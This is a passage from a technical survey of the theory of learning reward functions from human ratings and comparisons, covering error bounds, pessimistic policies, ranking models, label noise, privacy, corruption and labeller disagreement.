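*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes a similar dependence when the goal is to rank answers correctly. Citing Pukdee and colleagues (2026), it reports that the number of labels needed depends on how well connected the comparisons are and on the margin, the reward difference between the answers being ranked.

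### From the likelihood to an error bound

Let sᵢ be +1 if the labeller preferred aᵢ and −1 if not, and let σ be the logistic function. The learner picks the weights that minimise the negative log-likelihood

ℓ(θ) = −(1/n)·Σᵢ log σ(sᵢ⟨θ, zᵢ⟩)

among all θ of norm at most B. If the features have norm at most L, every reward lies between −LB and LB.

The proof by Zhu and colleagues weighs two things against each other: how steeply this loss rises away from the true weights θ*, and how far noise in the labels can shift its minimum. The second derivative of the loss is

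(1/n)·Σᵢ σ′(⟨θ, zᵢ⟩)·zᵢzᵢᵀ

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. Let γ be the smallest slope that any permitted reward difference can produce. The second derivative is then at least γΣ. Write Δ = θ̂ − θ* for the error in the estimated weights, and ‖Δ‖_Σ for sqrt(ΔᵀΣΔ). A Taylor expansion gives

ℓ(θ̂) ≥ ℓ(θ*) + ⟨∇ℓ(θ*), Δ⟩ + (γ/2)·‖Δ‖²_Σ

Since θ̂ has the lowest loss, ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ*), and therefore

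(γ/2)·‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ −⟨∇ℓ(θ*), Δ⟩

The gradient on the right is an average of n terms. Each is a feature difference multiplied by the gap between a label (0 or 1) and its true probability. These gaps average zero and never exceed 1 in size, so they largely cancel. With probability at least 1 − δ, the right side is at most of order sqrt((d + log(1/δ))/n) times the size of Δ. Dividing both sides by that size gives the error bound

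‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C·sqrt( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² )

Here C is a constant, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible when the pairs never differ in some direction. Setting λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n) makes the two terms equal, so the λ term increases the bound by a factor of only √2.

‖Δ‖²_Σ is the mean squared error of the estimated reward differences over the labelled pairs. The bound limits error only on comparisons like those in the data, so it holds for any dataset, however poor its coverage. A greedy policy can still pick an answer about which the comparisons give little information, and Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which this keeps happening as n grows.

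### What lopsided comparisons cost

If the labeller prefers the better answer with probability p, the slope σ′ equals p(1 − p), which is also the information that one comparison provides about the reward difference. This information is largest when the answers are equally good and falls quickly as the reward difference grows. The table shows how many comparisons of a single pair are needed to estimate its reward difference with a standard error of 0.1.

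| True reward difference | Better answer preferred | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 2 | 88% | 950 |
| 3 | 95% | 2,200 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 40,500 |

If two answers differ in reward by 6, there is a 78% chance that the first 100 labellers will all agree. Their agreement makes it clear which answer is better, but it would also be likely if the difference were 10, so it barely helps to tell a difference of 6 from one of 10.

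Zhu and colleagues state their error bound for pairs with γ = 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)), which would make the factor 1/γ² about 26 when LB = 1 and about 490 when LB = 3. It appears that LB in this formula should be 2LB, because two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by as much as 2LB. The proof in their appendix uses 2LB, as does their theorem for rankings split into pairs. The corrected factor is about 91 when LB = 1 and about 164,000 when LB = 3. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) restates the result with a factor that amounts to exp(4LB), which agrees with the corrected version.

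Even so, 1/γ² overstates the difficulty. The counts in the table grow like 1/γ, from 400 to about 40,500 as the slope falls from 1/4 to 1/405. The bound has an extra factor of 1/γ because the proof allows each label's noise to be as large as 1. In a lopsided comparison the label is nearly certain, so its noise is small, which partly makes up for the flat slope. The proof also uses the smallest slope the assumptions permit, even if every labelled pair is closely matched.

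### The pessimistic policy

The error bound defines a confidence set, which is an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂ containing every θ with ‖θ̂ − θ‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ f, where f is the right side of the bound. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the labelled pairs differ a lot. If the mean squared difference within pairs is 1 for one feature and 0.01 for another, the ellipsoid is about ten times as wide along the second feature.

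Zhu and colleagues value each policy by its average reward under the least favourable θ in this set. Let w(π) be the policy's average feature vector minus a fixed reference vector v, whose purpose will become clear below. Ignoring the cap on the norm of θ, the pessimistic value is

⟨θ̂, w(π)⟩ − f·‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) w(π)‖

and the algorithm, pessimistic MLE, returns the policy for which this is highest. As in the method of Li, Ma and Srebro for ratings, a single θ applies to all prompts.

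The guarantee follows from the three-bracket identity used for ratings. Subtracting v lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so it leaves the suboptimality unchanged. As before, only the first bracket can be positive if the confidence set contains the truth. In that bracket, both θ* and the least favourable θ lie within f of the estimate, which gives

suboptimality(π̂) ≤ 2f·‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) w(π*)‖

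The loss is at most an estimation error multiplied by a measure of coverage. Only the best policy's features appear in the coverage term, and the bound also holds with any other comparator in its place. Suppose the best policy's average differs from v by 0.5 in one of the two features above. The coverage term is about 0.5 if that feature is well covered and about 5 if it is poorly covered. The same guarantee takes 100 times as many labels in the poorly covered case. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches this bound's dependence on d, n and coverage.

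They simulated their four-action problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each sample size 100 times. As the number of comparisons grew, the MLE's error on the labelled pairs shrank, but the greedy policy based on it did not improve. The pessimistic policy used the same estimate, and its loss fell towards zero. The simulation confirms the theory on an example designed to make the two policies perform differently, but it doesn't measure how often real data resemble that example.

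### Why the reference vector matters

A penalty can reflect the uncertainty about one answer's reward when the labels are ratings, but with comparisons that uncertainty may be infinite even when the learner knows exactly which answer is better. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this as the reason for subtracting a baseline, since the confidence set describes preferences between two options rather than the reward of either one.

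Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with one prompt and two answers, whose features are φ(a₀) = (1, 1) and φ(a₁) = (1, 0). Every comparison has the feature difference (0, 1) or its negative, so

Σ = [0, 0; 0, 1]

The labels provide information only about the second weight. With v = 0 and λ = 0.01, the coverage term for a₀ is sqrt(1/0.01 + 1/1.01), or about 10, and it grows without limit as λ shrinks. Nearly all of it comes from the first feature, which can't affect the choice because both answers share it. With v = φ(a₁), the vector for a₀ becomes (0, 1), and its coverage term is about 1.

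The choice of v also affects which answer the algorithm picks, as the formula for the pessimistic value shows. Zhu and colleagues remark that subtracting a constant vector does not change the induced policy, but this is true for a greedy policy and not for the pessimistic one.

| Reference vector v | Penalty for a₀ | Penalty for a₁ | a₀ wins if its estimated advantage exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10.05f | 10.00f | 0.05f |
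| φ(a₁) | 1.00f | 0 | 1.00f |
| φ(a₀) | 0 | 1.00f | −1.00f |

With v = 0, the two huge penalties almost cancel and the algorithm is close to greedy. If v is instead φ(a₀) or φ(a₁), the algorithm treats that action as the default and switches only when the labels clearly favour the other.

Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) instead subtracts the value of a reference policy, which is the same as setting v to that policy's average features. The reference policy then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the learned policy's pessimistic value is at least zero. If the confidence set contains the truth, the learned policy is therefore at least as good as the reference policy, however poorly the data cover the best policy.

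### Rankings of several answers

When labellers rank K answers, the learner can fit the Plackett–Luce model to whole rankings or split them into pairs, as OpenAI did. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes that splitting keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking. If the Plackett–Luce model is correct, any two answers in a ranking follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so splitting does not bias the estimate. Both estimators then converge to the true weights as the number of rankings grows, provided the comparisons identify those weights.

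Zhu and colleagues compare the two by their asymptotic variance, which is the variance of the error for large n, multiplied by n. For the full-ranking MLE this is the inverse of the Fisher information, the smallest value that standard theory allows. For the split estimator it is

V = H⁻¹ · E[GGᵀ] · H⁻¹

where H is the average curvature of the split loss and G is the gradient from one ranking. If the pairs within a ranking were independent, E[GGᵀ] would equal H and the formula would reduce to H⁻¹. They are not independent, since a labeller who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C.

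The formulas are easy to evaluate when all K answers have the same reward. The table shows how many independent comparisons, spread evenly over the pairs, provide as much information as one ranking.

| Answers ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Value when fitted whole | Value when split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting therefore wastes about 6% of the rankings with K = 4 and about 12% with K = 9. Treating the resulting pairs as independent when computing the confidence set would be a worse mistake. In this example, the true variance is (K + 1)/3 times the variance calculated that way. With K = 9, the calculated standard errors would be too small by a factor of 1.8, so a pessimistic policy based on them would be much less cautious than intended. Zhu and colleagues avoid this error by treating each ranking as one observation.

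The finite-sample bounds favour the split estimator, whereas the asymptotic comparison favours the full-ranking MLE. The bound for the full-ranking MLE contains a factor K⁴ and uses γ = exp(−4LB), while the bound for the split estimator has no such factor and uses the larger γ for pairs. Taken literally, the bounds imply that with K = 4 and LB = 1, the full-ranking method needs about 8,400 times as many rankings as the split estimator. Zhu and colleagues attribute the dependence on K to a loose analysis. This is a good reason not to choose between methods by comparing upper bounds.

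Zhu and colleagues also simulated both estimators with K = 4 and K = 9 answers, using 10 to 500 rankings and drawing the features and true weights from a three-dimensional normal distribution. Both estimators' errors shrank with more data. The full-ranking MLE had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine answers, as the theory predicts. But the simulated labellers followed the Plackett–Luce model exactly. People may rank long lists less carefully, and the paper cites a recommendation to compare no more than seven options.

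### Reward functions of any form

This proof is hard to extend beyond linear rewards. When Zhu and colleagues allow the reward to be a nonlinear function of the weights, their error bound gains a term that stays constant as the number of labels grows. Zhan and colleagues avoid this term by defining the confidence set as all reward functions in a chosen class whose log-likelihood is within ζ of the maximum.

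Suppose 73 of 100 labellers prefer the first of two answers, and ζ = 2. The set contains reward differences from about 0.56 to 1.46. If there is only one comparison and the first answer wins, the set contains every difference above −1.85, up to any cap the class imposes. A pessimistic learner would assume −1.85, so a single win would not make it favour the first answer. The set widens when data are scarce, without a covariance matrix or a separate penalty.

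Zhan and colleagues then choose the policy with the highest value under the least favourable reward in the set, after subtracting the value of a reference distribution of answers. Their measure of coverage, C_r, is the largest value over the class of

(error in the average reward difference between the target policy and the reference) / (root-mean-square error in reward differences on the labelled pairs)

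or zero if no reward function makes this positive. The target policy is the comparator. C_r is small if every reward function that fits the labelled pairs also values the target policy about correctly. With a large enough ζ, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

suboptimality(π̂) ≤ c·C_r·κ·sqrt( log(N/δ)/n )

where c is a constant, κ = 1/γ, and N measures the size of the reward class. For d linear features, log N is of order d apart from logarithms, and C_r (calculated on the actual data) is at most the coverage term in Zhu and colleagues' bound. The general theorem therefore recovers the linear one, up to logarithms.

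C_r is also related to the earlier coefficient C*. Suppose the two answers in each pair are drawn independently from distributions μ₀ and μ₁, and μ₁ is also the reference. By Jensen's inequality, the numerator of C_r is at most the root-mean-square error over pairs with one answer from the target policy and one from μ₁. Replacing the target policy with μ₀ reduces the mean square by a factor of at most C*, so C_r ≤ √C*. Answer D in the introduction's table had C* = 50, so its C_r is at most about 7. It can be much smaller if D shares features with the other answers, and it is zero if the reference always gives D.

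For language models, the ratio C* applies to whole answers, because labellers judge whole answers. If the target policy is 1.1 times as likely as the behaviour policy to choose each of 100 tokens, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. Zhan and colleagues prove that bounding the ratio at each step is not enough in general. In some problems the ratio is at most 2 at every step, but no method can make the loss vanish, even with unlimited comparisons. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that learning offline from comparisons of whole trajectories is strictly harder than learning from a reward at each step, where coverage of the steps is enough.

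Zhan and colleagues also analyse a greedy policy for comparisons between single actions. The policy needs no confidence set, but the analysis assumes that near-ties for the best action are rare. Their simple condition for adequate coverage is also hard to meet, because one action in each pair must come from a distribution that gives every possible action some probability. For a language model, this would mean comparing many good answers with random text, and the good answer would almost always win.

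The main obstacle to using Zhan and colleagues' pessimistic method is that finding the best policy under the least favourable reward is computationally hard in general. For practical use, they suggest replacing the likelihood constraint with a penalty.

### The reward range since 2025

The factor κ grows exponentially with the range of rewards. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reduces its effect for fixed data by processing the labels one at a time and weighting each pair by the slope of the logistic curve near the current estimate. The paper's bound replaces Σ with a matrix that uses these weights, so a close pair counts for more than a pair with a clear favourite. This removes κ from the front of the bound, although some of it can remain inside the matrix. In the worst case, the number of labels needed grows like κ instead of κ², the same rate as in the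 table of single-pair comparisons.

The next table shows the difference for d = 50, a coverage term of 2 and a target loss of 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Bound | LB = 1 | LB = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 1.8 million labels | 3.3 billion |
| Li, Qian and colleagues, worst case | 190,000 | 8.1 million |
| Li, Qian and colleagues, all labelled pairs equally good | 80,000 | 80,000 |

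The ratios between the figures are informative, although the figures themselves aren't realistic requirements. The permitted range of rewards hardly matters when the labelled pairs are close, but the exponential dependence on that range remains when the pairs are lopsided.

This exponential dependence on rewards remains in other recent proofs for fixed data. The analysis in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) has a factor of (3 + e^R)², where R is the bound on rewards. With R = 6, this factor is about 165,000. The constants in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also depend exponentially on the range of total rewards.

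*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes its algorithm as the first without this dependence, and argues that the dependence was a weakness of earlier algorithms, not just of their proofs. However, its algorithm is online and relies on exploration to collect informative comparisons.

Suppose A's reward is 6 higher than B's and C's is 7 higher than B's, and the data contain comparisons of A with B and C with B, but none of A with C. A wins 99.75% of its comparisons and C wins 99.91%. The learner needs about 5,500 comparisons of each kind to separate these rates by two standard errors. If labellers compared A with C directly, C would win 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons would be enough. A learner with fixed data can't request those comparisons, and better analysis of the same labels won't supply them. The people who collect the data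 can include them, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) accordingly recommends comparing answers that are relatively close in reward.

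## Bias, noise and disagreement in human labels

The bounds for ratings assume that an action's labels average to its true reward. The bounds for comparisons assume that everybody's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the same reward. Under these assumptions, labellers make only random errors, which average out with more labels. Departures from the assumptions leave an error that no amount of data removes.

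### Ratings that distort the reward

A common model of ratings adds two terms to the true reward:

rating = r(x, a) + bias(x, a) + noise

Averaging many ratings removes the noise but not the bias. Ji and colleagues object that, under this model, an unknown bias makes the true reward impossible to recover, and labellers may on average rate a worse action above the best one. They propose a model in which the rating is h(r, e), a function of the true reward r and a normally distributed error e. They require h̄(r), the average rating of actions whose true reward is r, to increase with r. Better actions therefore get higher ratings on average, although the gaps between ratings may be badly distorted.

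Their running example is

h(r, e) = r² + r²·e·|e|, which gives h̄(r) = r²

They describe this as a labeller with extreme standards, who marks poor answers down and good answers up. But the formula lowers every reward strictly between 0 and 1, for example from 0.3 to 0.09 and from 0.9 to 0.81.

The distortion matters most near zero. An answer with a true reward of 0.1 has an average rating of 0.01, so a learner whose average ratings are off by 0.01 can confuse it with one with zero reward and lose 0.1 in true reward. The next table shows how many ratings per answer it takes to separate two average ratings by two standard errors, if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3.

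| True rewards of the two answers | Ratings of each if h̄(r) = r | Ratings of each if h̄(r) = r² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0 | 72 | 7,200 |
| 0.05 and 0 | 290 | 115,000 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 72 | 25 |

The error in an average of n ratings shrinks like n^(−1/2). Near zero, the loss in reward is the square root of that error, so it shrinks like n^(−1/4). Halving the loss therefore takes 16 times as many labels instead of four. In the last row, the same distortion makes good answers easier to tell apart, so the slow rate is a worst case for prompts where even the best answer is poor.

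Ji and colleagues prove that LCB, with any penalty, can have this slow rate even when the data cover all actions equally. They also prove an upper bound of the same order when the data cover only the best policy and the penalty suits the noise. Both results use a single bound on the variance of ratings at all reward levels. In the running example, the noise shrinks as r² does, so two poor answers are easier to tell apart than they appear in the table.

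In another theorem, they construct problems with C* = 2 in which LCB keeps losing a constant amount of reward. Its penalty depends only on the variance of the ratings, but the noise, e·|e|, has heavier tails than a normal distribution with the same variance. If e has a standard deviation of 1, e·|e| exceeds 9 about once in 740 ratings, compared with about once in 10 million for a normal variable with the same variance. A rarely labelled action can therefore get an extreme rating that the penalty doesn't offset.

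A larger penalty fixes this. Ji and colleagues raise the log(SM/δ) term under the square root to the power q, where q describes how heavy the tails are. With 1,000 context–action pairs, δ = 0.05 and q = 2, the penalty becomes about three times as large. They consider it unrealistic to expect a learner to know the noise distribution, but ratings on a fixed scale avoid this difficulty because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any labels between 0 and 1.

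### Whether comparisons avoid the problem

Ji and colleagues show that pessimistic MLE keeps the n^(−1/2) rate when comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The apparent advantage over ratings comes from a setting where only the ratings are distorted, so the paper also analyses labellers whose choices follow the formula with h̄(r) in place of r.

For one prompt with two answers and values of h̄ between 0 and 1, they prove that

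(ratings needed) / (comparisons needed) < σ²/4

where σ² measures the noise in the ratings. Ratings then need fewer labels whenever σ is at most 2. A direct calculation for two nearly equal answers gives a ratio of about σ² instead of σ²/4, which would put the break-even point at σ = 1. The conclusion survives this correction, because ratings between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. For the answers with true rewards of 0.1 and 0, it takes 14,400 ratings in total or about 160,000 comparisons to separate them by two standard errors.

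But the result depends on the scale of the rewards. If h̄ never exceeds 1, labellers prefer even the best possible answer to the worst only 73% of the time. If their choices instead depended on five times the difference in h̄, about 6,400 comparisons would be enough, fewer than the 14,400 ratings. So we can't tell from theory alone which kind of label is better. Ji and colleagues think it reasonable to believe that comparisons are less biased and noisy, because comparisons have worked well in systems such as InstructGPT. That is plausible, but comparisons could also have worked well for other reasons.

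### The cost of random flips

Labellers misread answers and click the wrong button. Suppose each comparison label flips with probability p, independently of everything else. If labellers would prefer the first answer with probability q, the data show it winning with probability

q′ = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = p + (1 − 2p)q

The flips move all win rates towards 50%. With a flip probability of p = 0.25, a 60% win rate becomes 55% and a 95% win rate becomes about 73%.

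To find the cost, recall that q changes with the reward difference at a rate of q(1 − q). The observed rate q′ changes only (1 − 2p) times as fast, and the variance of one observed label is q′(1 − q′). The information in one label is the squared rate of change divided by the variance:

information = (1 − 2p)² · [q(1 − q)]² / [q′(1 − q′)]

For evenly matched answers, q and q′ are both 1/2, and the information per label is (1 − 2p)²/4, compared with 1/4 without flips. So n labels with flips are as informative as (1 − 2p)²n labels without them. The learner needs four times as many labels when p = 0.25 and a hundred times as many when p = 0.45.

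Flips do more damage when one answer is much better than the other. The table gives the number of comparisons needed to estimate a reward difference with a standard error of 0.1, assuming the learner knows p.

| True reward difference | No flips | 10% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 625 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 510 | 870 | 2,450 |
| 3 | 2,200 | 9,100 | 39,000 |

When one answer is much better than the other, the rare labels that favour the worse answer show how large the difference is, and label flips produce many false ones. Identifying only which answer is better still takes few labels in the last row.

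A learner that ignores the flips also infers inconsistent reward differences. With p = 0.25, a true difference of 1.5 looks like 0.66, and a true difference of 3 looks like 0.98. If A is 1.5 better than B and B is 1.5 better than C, adding the two inferred differences puts A 1.32 above C, but comparing A with C directly gives 0.98. No single reward fits all three pairs exactly, even with unlimited data.

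If p is known, the learner can correct for the flipped labels. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* replaces each recorded label z, which is 0 or 1, with (z − p)/(1 − 2p). With p = 0.25, a recorded 1 becomes 1.5 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.5. The corrected values have mean q, as the labels did before any were flipped, but they are more spread out, so the learner needs more of them to reach the same accuracy.

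### Private and corrupted labels

Flips can also be deliberate. A person may not want a developer to know which answer they preferred on a medical or political question. Randomised response protects them by flipping each label with a known probability p before anyone else sees it. With p = 0.25, any recorded label is at most three times as likely under one true preference as under the other, so it reveals little about the person. Local differential privacy is a formal privacy standard that limits this ratio.

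Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, derive the same reduction in effective sample size, from n to (1 − 2p)²n, for a pessimistic learner with a general class of rewards. The number of labels needed grows quickly as privacy gets stronger. If the ratio may be at most 1.1, p is about 0.476 and the learner needs roughly 440 times as many labels. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis* notes that its privacy factor matches a known lower bound, so a better algorithm can't avoid this increase. The paper also improves the guarantee for DPO trained on randomly flipped labels, from the n^(−1/4) rate proved in an earlier analysis to n^(−1/2).

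Deliberate corruption is harder to handle than random flipping. Suppose an adversary can inspect the dataset and change up to a fraction α of the labels. If 52% of labellers prefer A to B, an adversary who changes 5% of the labels can reduce A's share to 47%. Collecting more labels wouldn't correct this if the adversary could still change 5% of them. The error bound in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis* therefore includes a term proportional to √α, which doesn't shrink as n grows. If the comparisons cover every direction in feature space, the term is proportional to α instead, so reducing the corruption from 4% to 1% cuts the term to a quarter rather than a half.

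The order of privacy and corruption also matters. If the adversary acts before the labels go through randomised response, changing 5% of them shifts the estimated share by 5 percentage points. If the adversary acts afterwards, the observed share shifts by 5 points, and the learner's correction for the flips turns this into 10 points when p = 0.25. In general, correcting for the flips multiplies the effect of corruption after privatisation by 1/(1 − 2p). *A Unified Theoretical Analysis* proves bounds with this extra factor for linear models and reports the same difference between the two orders in experiments with GPT2-large. *SquareχPO* (2025) studies the same two orders with a different model of corruption.

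### How consistent labellers are

Published agreement rates give a rough idea of how noisy real labels are. *TaP* (2025), which presents a framework for generating preference data, compared annotators on 300 randomly selected samples. Agreement was nearly 80% between pairs of human annotators, close to 80% between humans and language models (90% in the best case), and more than 90% between language models.

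If two labels agree 80% of the time, independent flips can affect at most about 11% of labels. If people would otherwise always agree and each label flips with probability p, two labels match with probability (1 − p)² + p², which equals 0.8 when p is about 0.11. Close comparisons also cause disagreement, so p is lower if the data contain any. Flips therefore multiply the number of labels needed for an even comparison by at most 1.7.

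An 80% agreement rate between labellers can arise in different ways. For every pair of answers, each labeller might have an 89% chance of preferring the more popular one, or labellers might agree completely on 60% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. They might also share a bias, which raises agreement.

Asking the same person twice helps separate individual inconsistency from disagreement between people. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the ratings that individual annotators gave to near-duplicate material on a scale of about 100 points. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. The PluriHarms figure overstates inconsistency because four of the prompt pairs differed in meaning and deserved different ratings. On the three prompt pairs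 they judged equivalent, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which an annotator had given identical material clearly different ratings. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers that people give without having an opinion. In another 14, they thought the annotator had formed a preference on the spot from whichever consideration came to mind. The researchers assigned these categories by reading the content, so the split is only suggestive.

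Inconsistency alone is compatible with the Bradley–Terry model, but in PluriHarms it was also related to how severely annotators rated harm, which is more serious. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise around a common average. The pattern could also arise because an annotator who rates nearly everything 100 will be both consistent and severe. The study leaves open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

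Labellers who agree with each other may still disagree with the researchers who designed the task. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human preferences contradicted the built-in reward in 60% of cases on one simulated robot-hand task and 55% on another. The paper attributes this to noisy labels, and in separate simulated tasks, all the preference-based methods it tested got worse as the share of flipped labels approached 50%. But random errors alone would not push the contradiction rate above 50%, except by chance. The labellers may have been judging something other than the built-in reward, such as how natural the movement looked.

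### When no single reward fits

Labellers who never make mistakes can still produce data that no single reward function fits. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward function that matched these majorities would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible.

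If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the MLE gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for each pair, although the true figure is 67%. A gets the highest reward if the data contain only comparisons of A with B and B with C, but B does if they contain only comparisons of B with C and C with A. The answer with the highest reward therefore depends on which pairs people labelled, and more labels for the same pairs only make the learner more confident in it.

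In a milder case, people agree about what is better but differ in how reliably they choose it. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the reward difference by a number for each annotator, which is larger for more reliable people. Suppose half the annotators have a multiplier of 0.2 and half have 5. If the true reward differences for two pairs of responses are 1 and 3, a learner that pools the labels will estimate about 1.2 and 1.5. The order is right, but the second estimate is only about a quarter larger than the first, when it should be three times as large. Liu and colleagues note that a fixed multiplier for each person may be too simple, because someone can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others.

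When people want different things, there are several candidates for the true reward in the definition of suboptimality, and a more flexible model doesn't by itself determine which one to use. Liu and colleagues list average utility, the utility of a subgroup, personalised utility and a robust combination. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that several conflicting judgements can all be valid, and warns that methods designed for diverse preferences may still reduce several acceptable answers to one target. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some apparent disagreement over values may come from the instructions. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, clearer instructions might help more than a personalised model.

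One response is to make the reward depend on who is judging. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use the model

r(u, x, a) = uᵀΘφ(x, a)

where u is a list of features of the person, such as age and education, and Θ is a matrix of unknown weights. Asked what a star is, a scientist may want an account of plasma and gravity, while a small child may prefer "a giant glowing ball". The model can represent both preferences.

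With 20 personal features and 4,096 answer features, Θ has 81,920 entries, which makes it hard to estimate. Lee and colleagues assume that it has a low rank k, which means that people differ along only k underlying tastes. Each person gives each taste some weight, and each answer satisfies each taste to some degree. The number of unknowns is then at most (20 + 4,096)k, or 12,348 with k = 3. This number replaces 81,920 under the square root in their bound on suboptimality, so the same bound requires about 6.6 times fewer labels if the other terms stay the same.

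Their algorithm uses part of the data to find the underlying tastes. It then rotates the features to align with them, drops the part of Θ that should be close to zero, and applies pessimistic MLE to the remaining weights using the rest of the data. The proof requires the combined features of people and answers to vary in every direction, a stronger condition than covering one good policy. It also needs a fairly accurate starting estimate of Θ.

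If the policy's input includes information about the user, it can personalise its answer. Otherwise, it can still choose one answer for a population that differs from the labellers. For example, a developer whose labels come mostly from college students could use the model to choose answers for preschool children, provided the labels show how preferences change with age.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with a greedy policy and ordinary pessimistic MLE, using 1,000 to 10,000 simulated comparisons. Their method lost the least reward, and the greedy policy lost the most. The advantage narrowed as they raised the true rank from 1 to 5. They report a similar advantage on PersonalLLM, but that test also used simulated people. Lee and colleagues drew the personal features at random, described each answer by its scores from ten reward models, and generated the labels from the Bradley–Terry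 formula with a low-rank Θ. The experiments show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they don't test whether human preferences have a low rank.

### Bias that all labellers share

A bias that all labellers share causes no disagreement, so neither agreement rates nor personalised models reveal it. Suppose a short answer has a true reward of 0.70 and a long one 0.65, and labellers on average add 0.10 to the rating of any long answer. With 10,000 ratings of each, the estimates will be close to 0.70 and 0.75. The LCB penalty used earlier, with 51 actions and δ = 0.05, is then about 0.02, which gives lower bounds of about 0.68 and 0.73. The long answer's lower bound is well above its true reward, and LCB picks that answer and loses 0.05 in true reward.

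In this case, more ratings make the 95% confidence interval less likely to contain the true value, because the interval accounts only for sampling error, not bias. With 100 ratings, the penalty is about 0.20 and the interval around the long answer's estimate will usually contain the true value. After about 380 ratings, the penalty falls below the bias of 0.10 and the interval will usually miss the true value. As the number of ratings grows further, the interval will almost always miss it.

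Repeating the earlier proof with biased labels gives

loss ≤ 2b(a*) + bias(â) − bias(a*)

where a* is the best action and â the chosen one. The first term shrinks with more labels and the other two don't. If labellers are equally generous to every answer, the biases cancel. For the same reason, subtracting an extra 0.10 from every lower bound would make the bounds valid again without changing which answer LCB picks. To avoid the mistake, the learner would have to know that long answers in particular deserve a larger penalty.

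Comparisons have the same weakness. If labellers act as though length added 0.5 to the reward, their choices still follow the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, but with the wrong reward. The likelihood is as high as it would be for unbiased labels, and the ellipsoid used by pessimistic MLE shrinks around the wrong weights. Several reward models trained on the same labels would learn the same preference for length, so their agreement wouldn't reveal it either. Ji and colleagues' model excludes this case by assuming that the average rating depends only on the true reward, so two equally good answers get the same average rating whatever their length or style.

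Good data collection can turn some shared biases into ordinary noise. Suppose that half the time labellers pick whichever answer comes first, without reading either. If a new model's answer always comes first, it will win 75% of comparisons against an equally good answer, and more labels won't correct this. If the order is random, the same habit has the same effect as randomly flipping a quarter of the labels, so the learner needs four times as many labels to compare evenly matched answers but has no lasting bias. A learner with fixed data can correct for the order only if it varied and somebody recorded it.

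## Counterexamples and lower bounds

The guarantees for LCB and pessimistic MLE bound how much a cautious learner can lose. Theorists have also found counterexamples in which a greedy learner loses more, and lower bounds showing that no method could lose less. However, they have also found problems on which caution is the wrong choice.

### A greedy policy that more data cannot fix

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt, four answers and a linear reward with weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

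| Answer | Features | True reward | Comparisons in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1, all with a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with a₁, one with a₃ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one, with a₂ |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

Answers a₁ and a₂ differ only in the second feature, so comparing them provides information only about the second weight. The best answer, a₄, never appears in the data, but it differs from a₃ exactly as a₁ differs from a₂, so the learner can infer that a₄ is better than a₃. The first weight determines whether a₁ and a₂ are better or worse than a₃ and a₄, and only the single comparison of a₂ with a₃ provides information about it.

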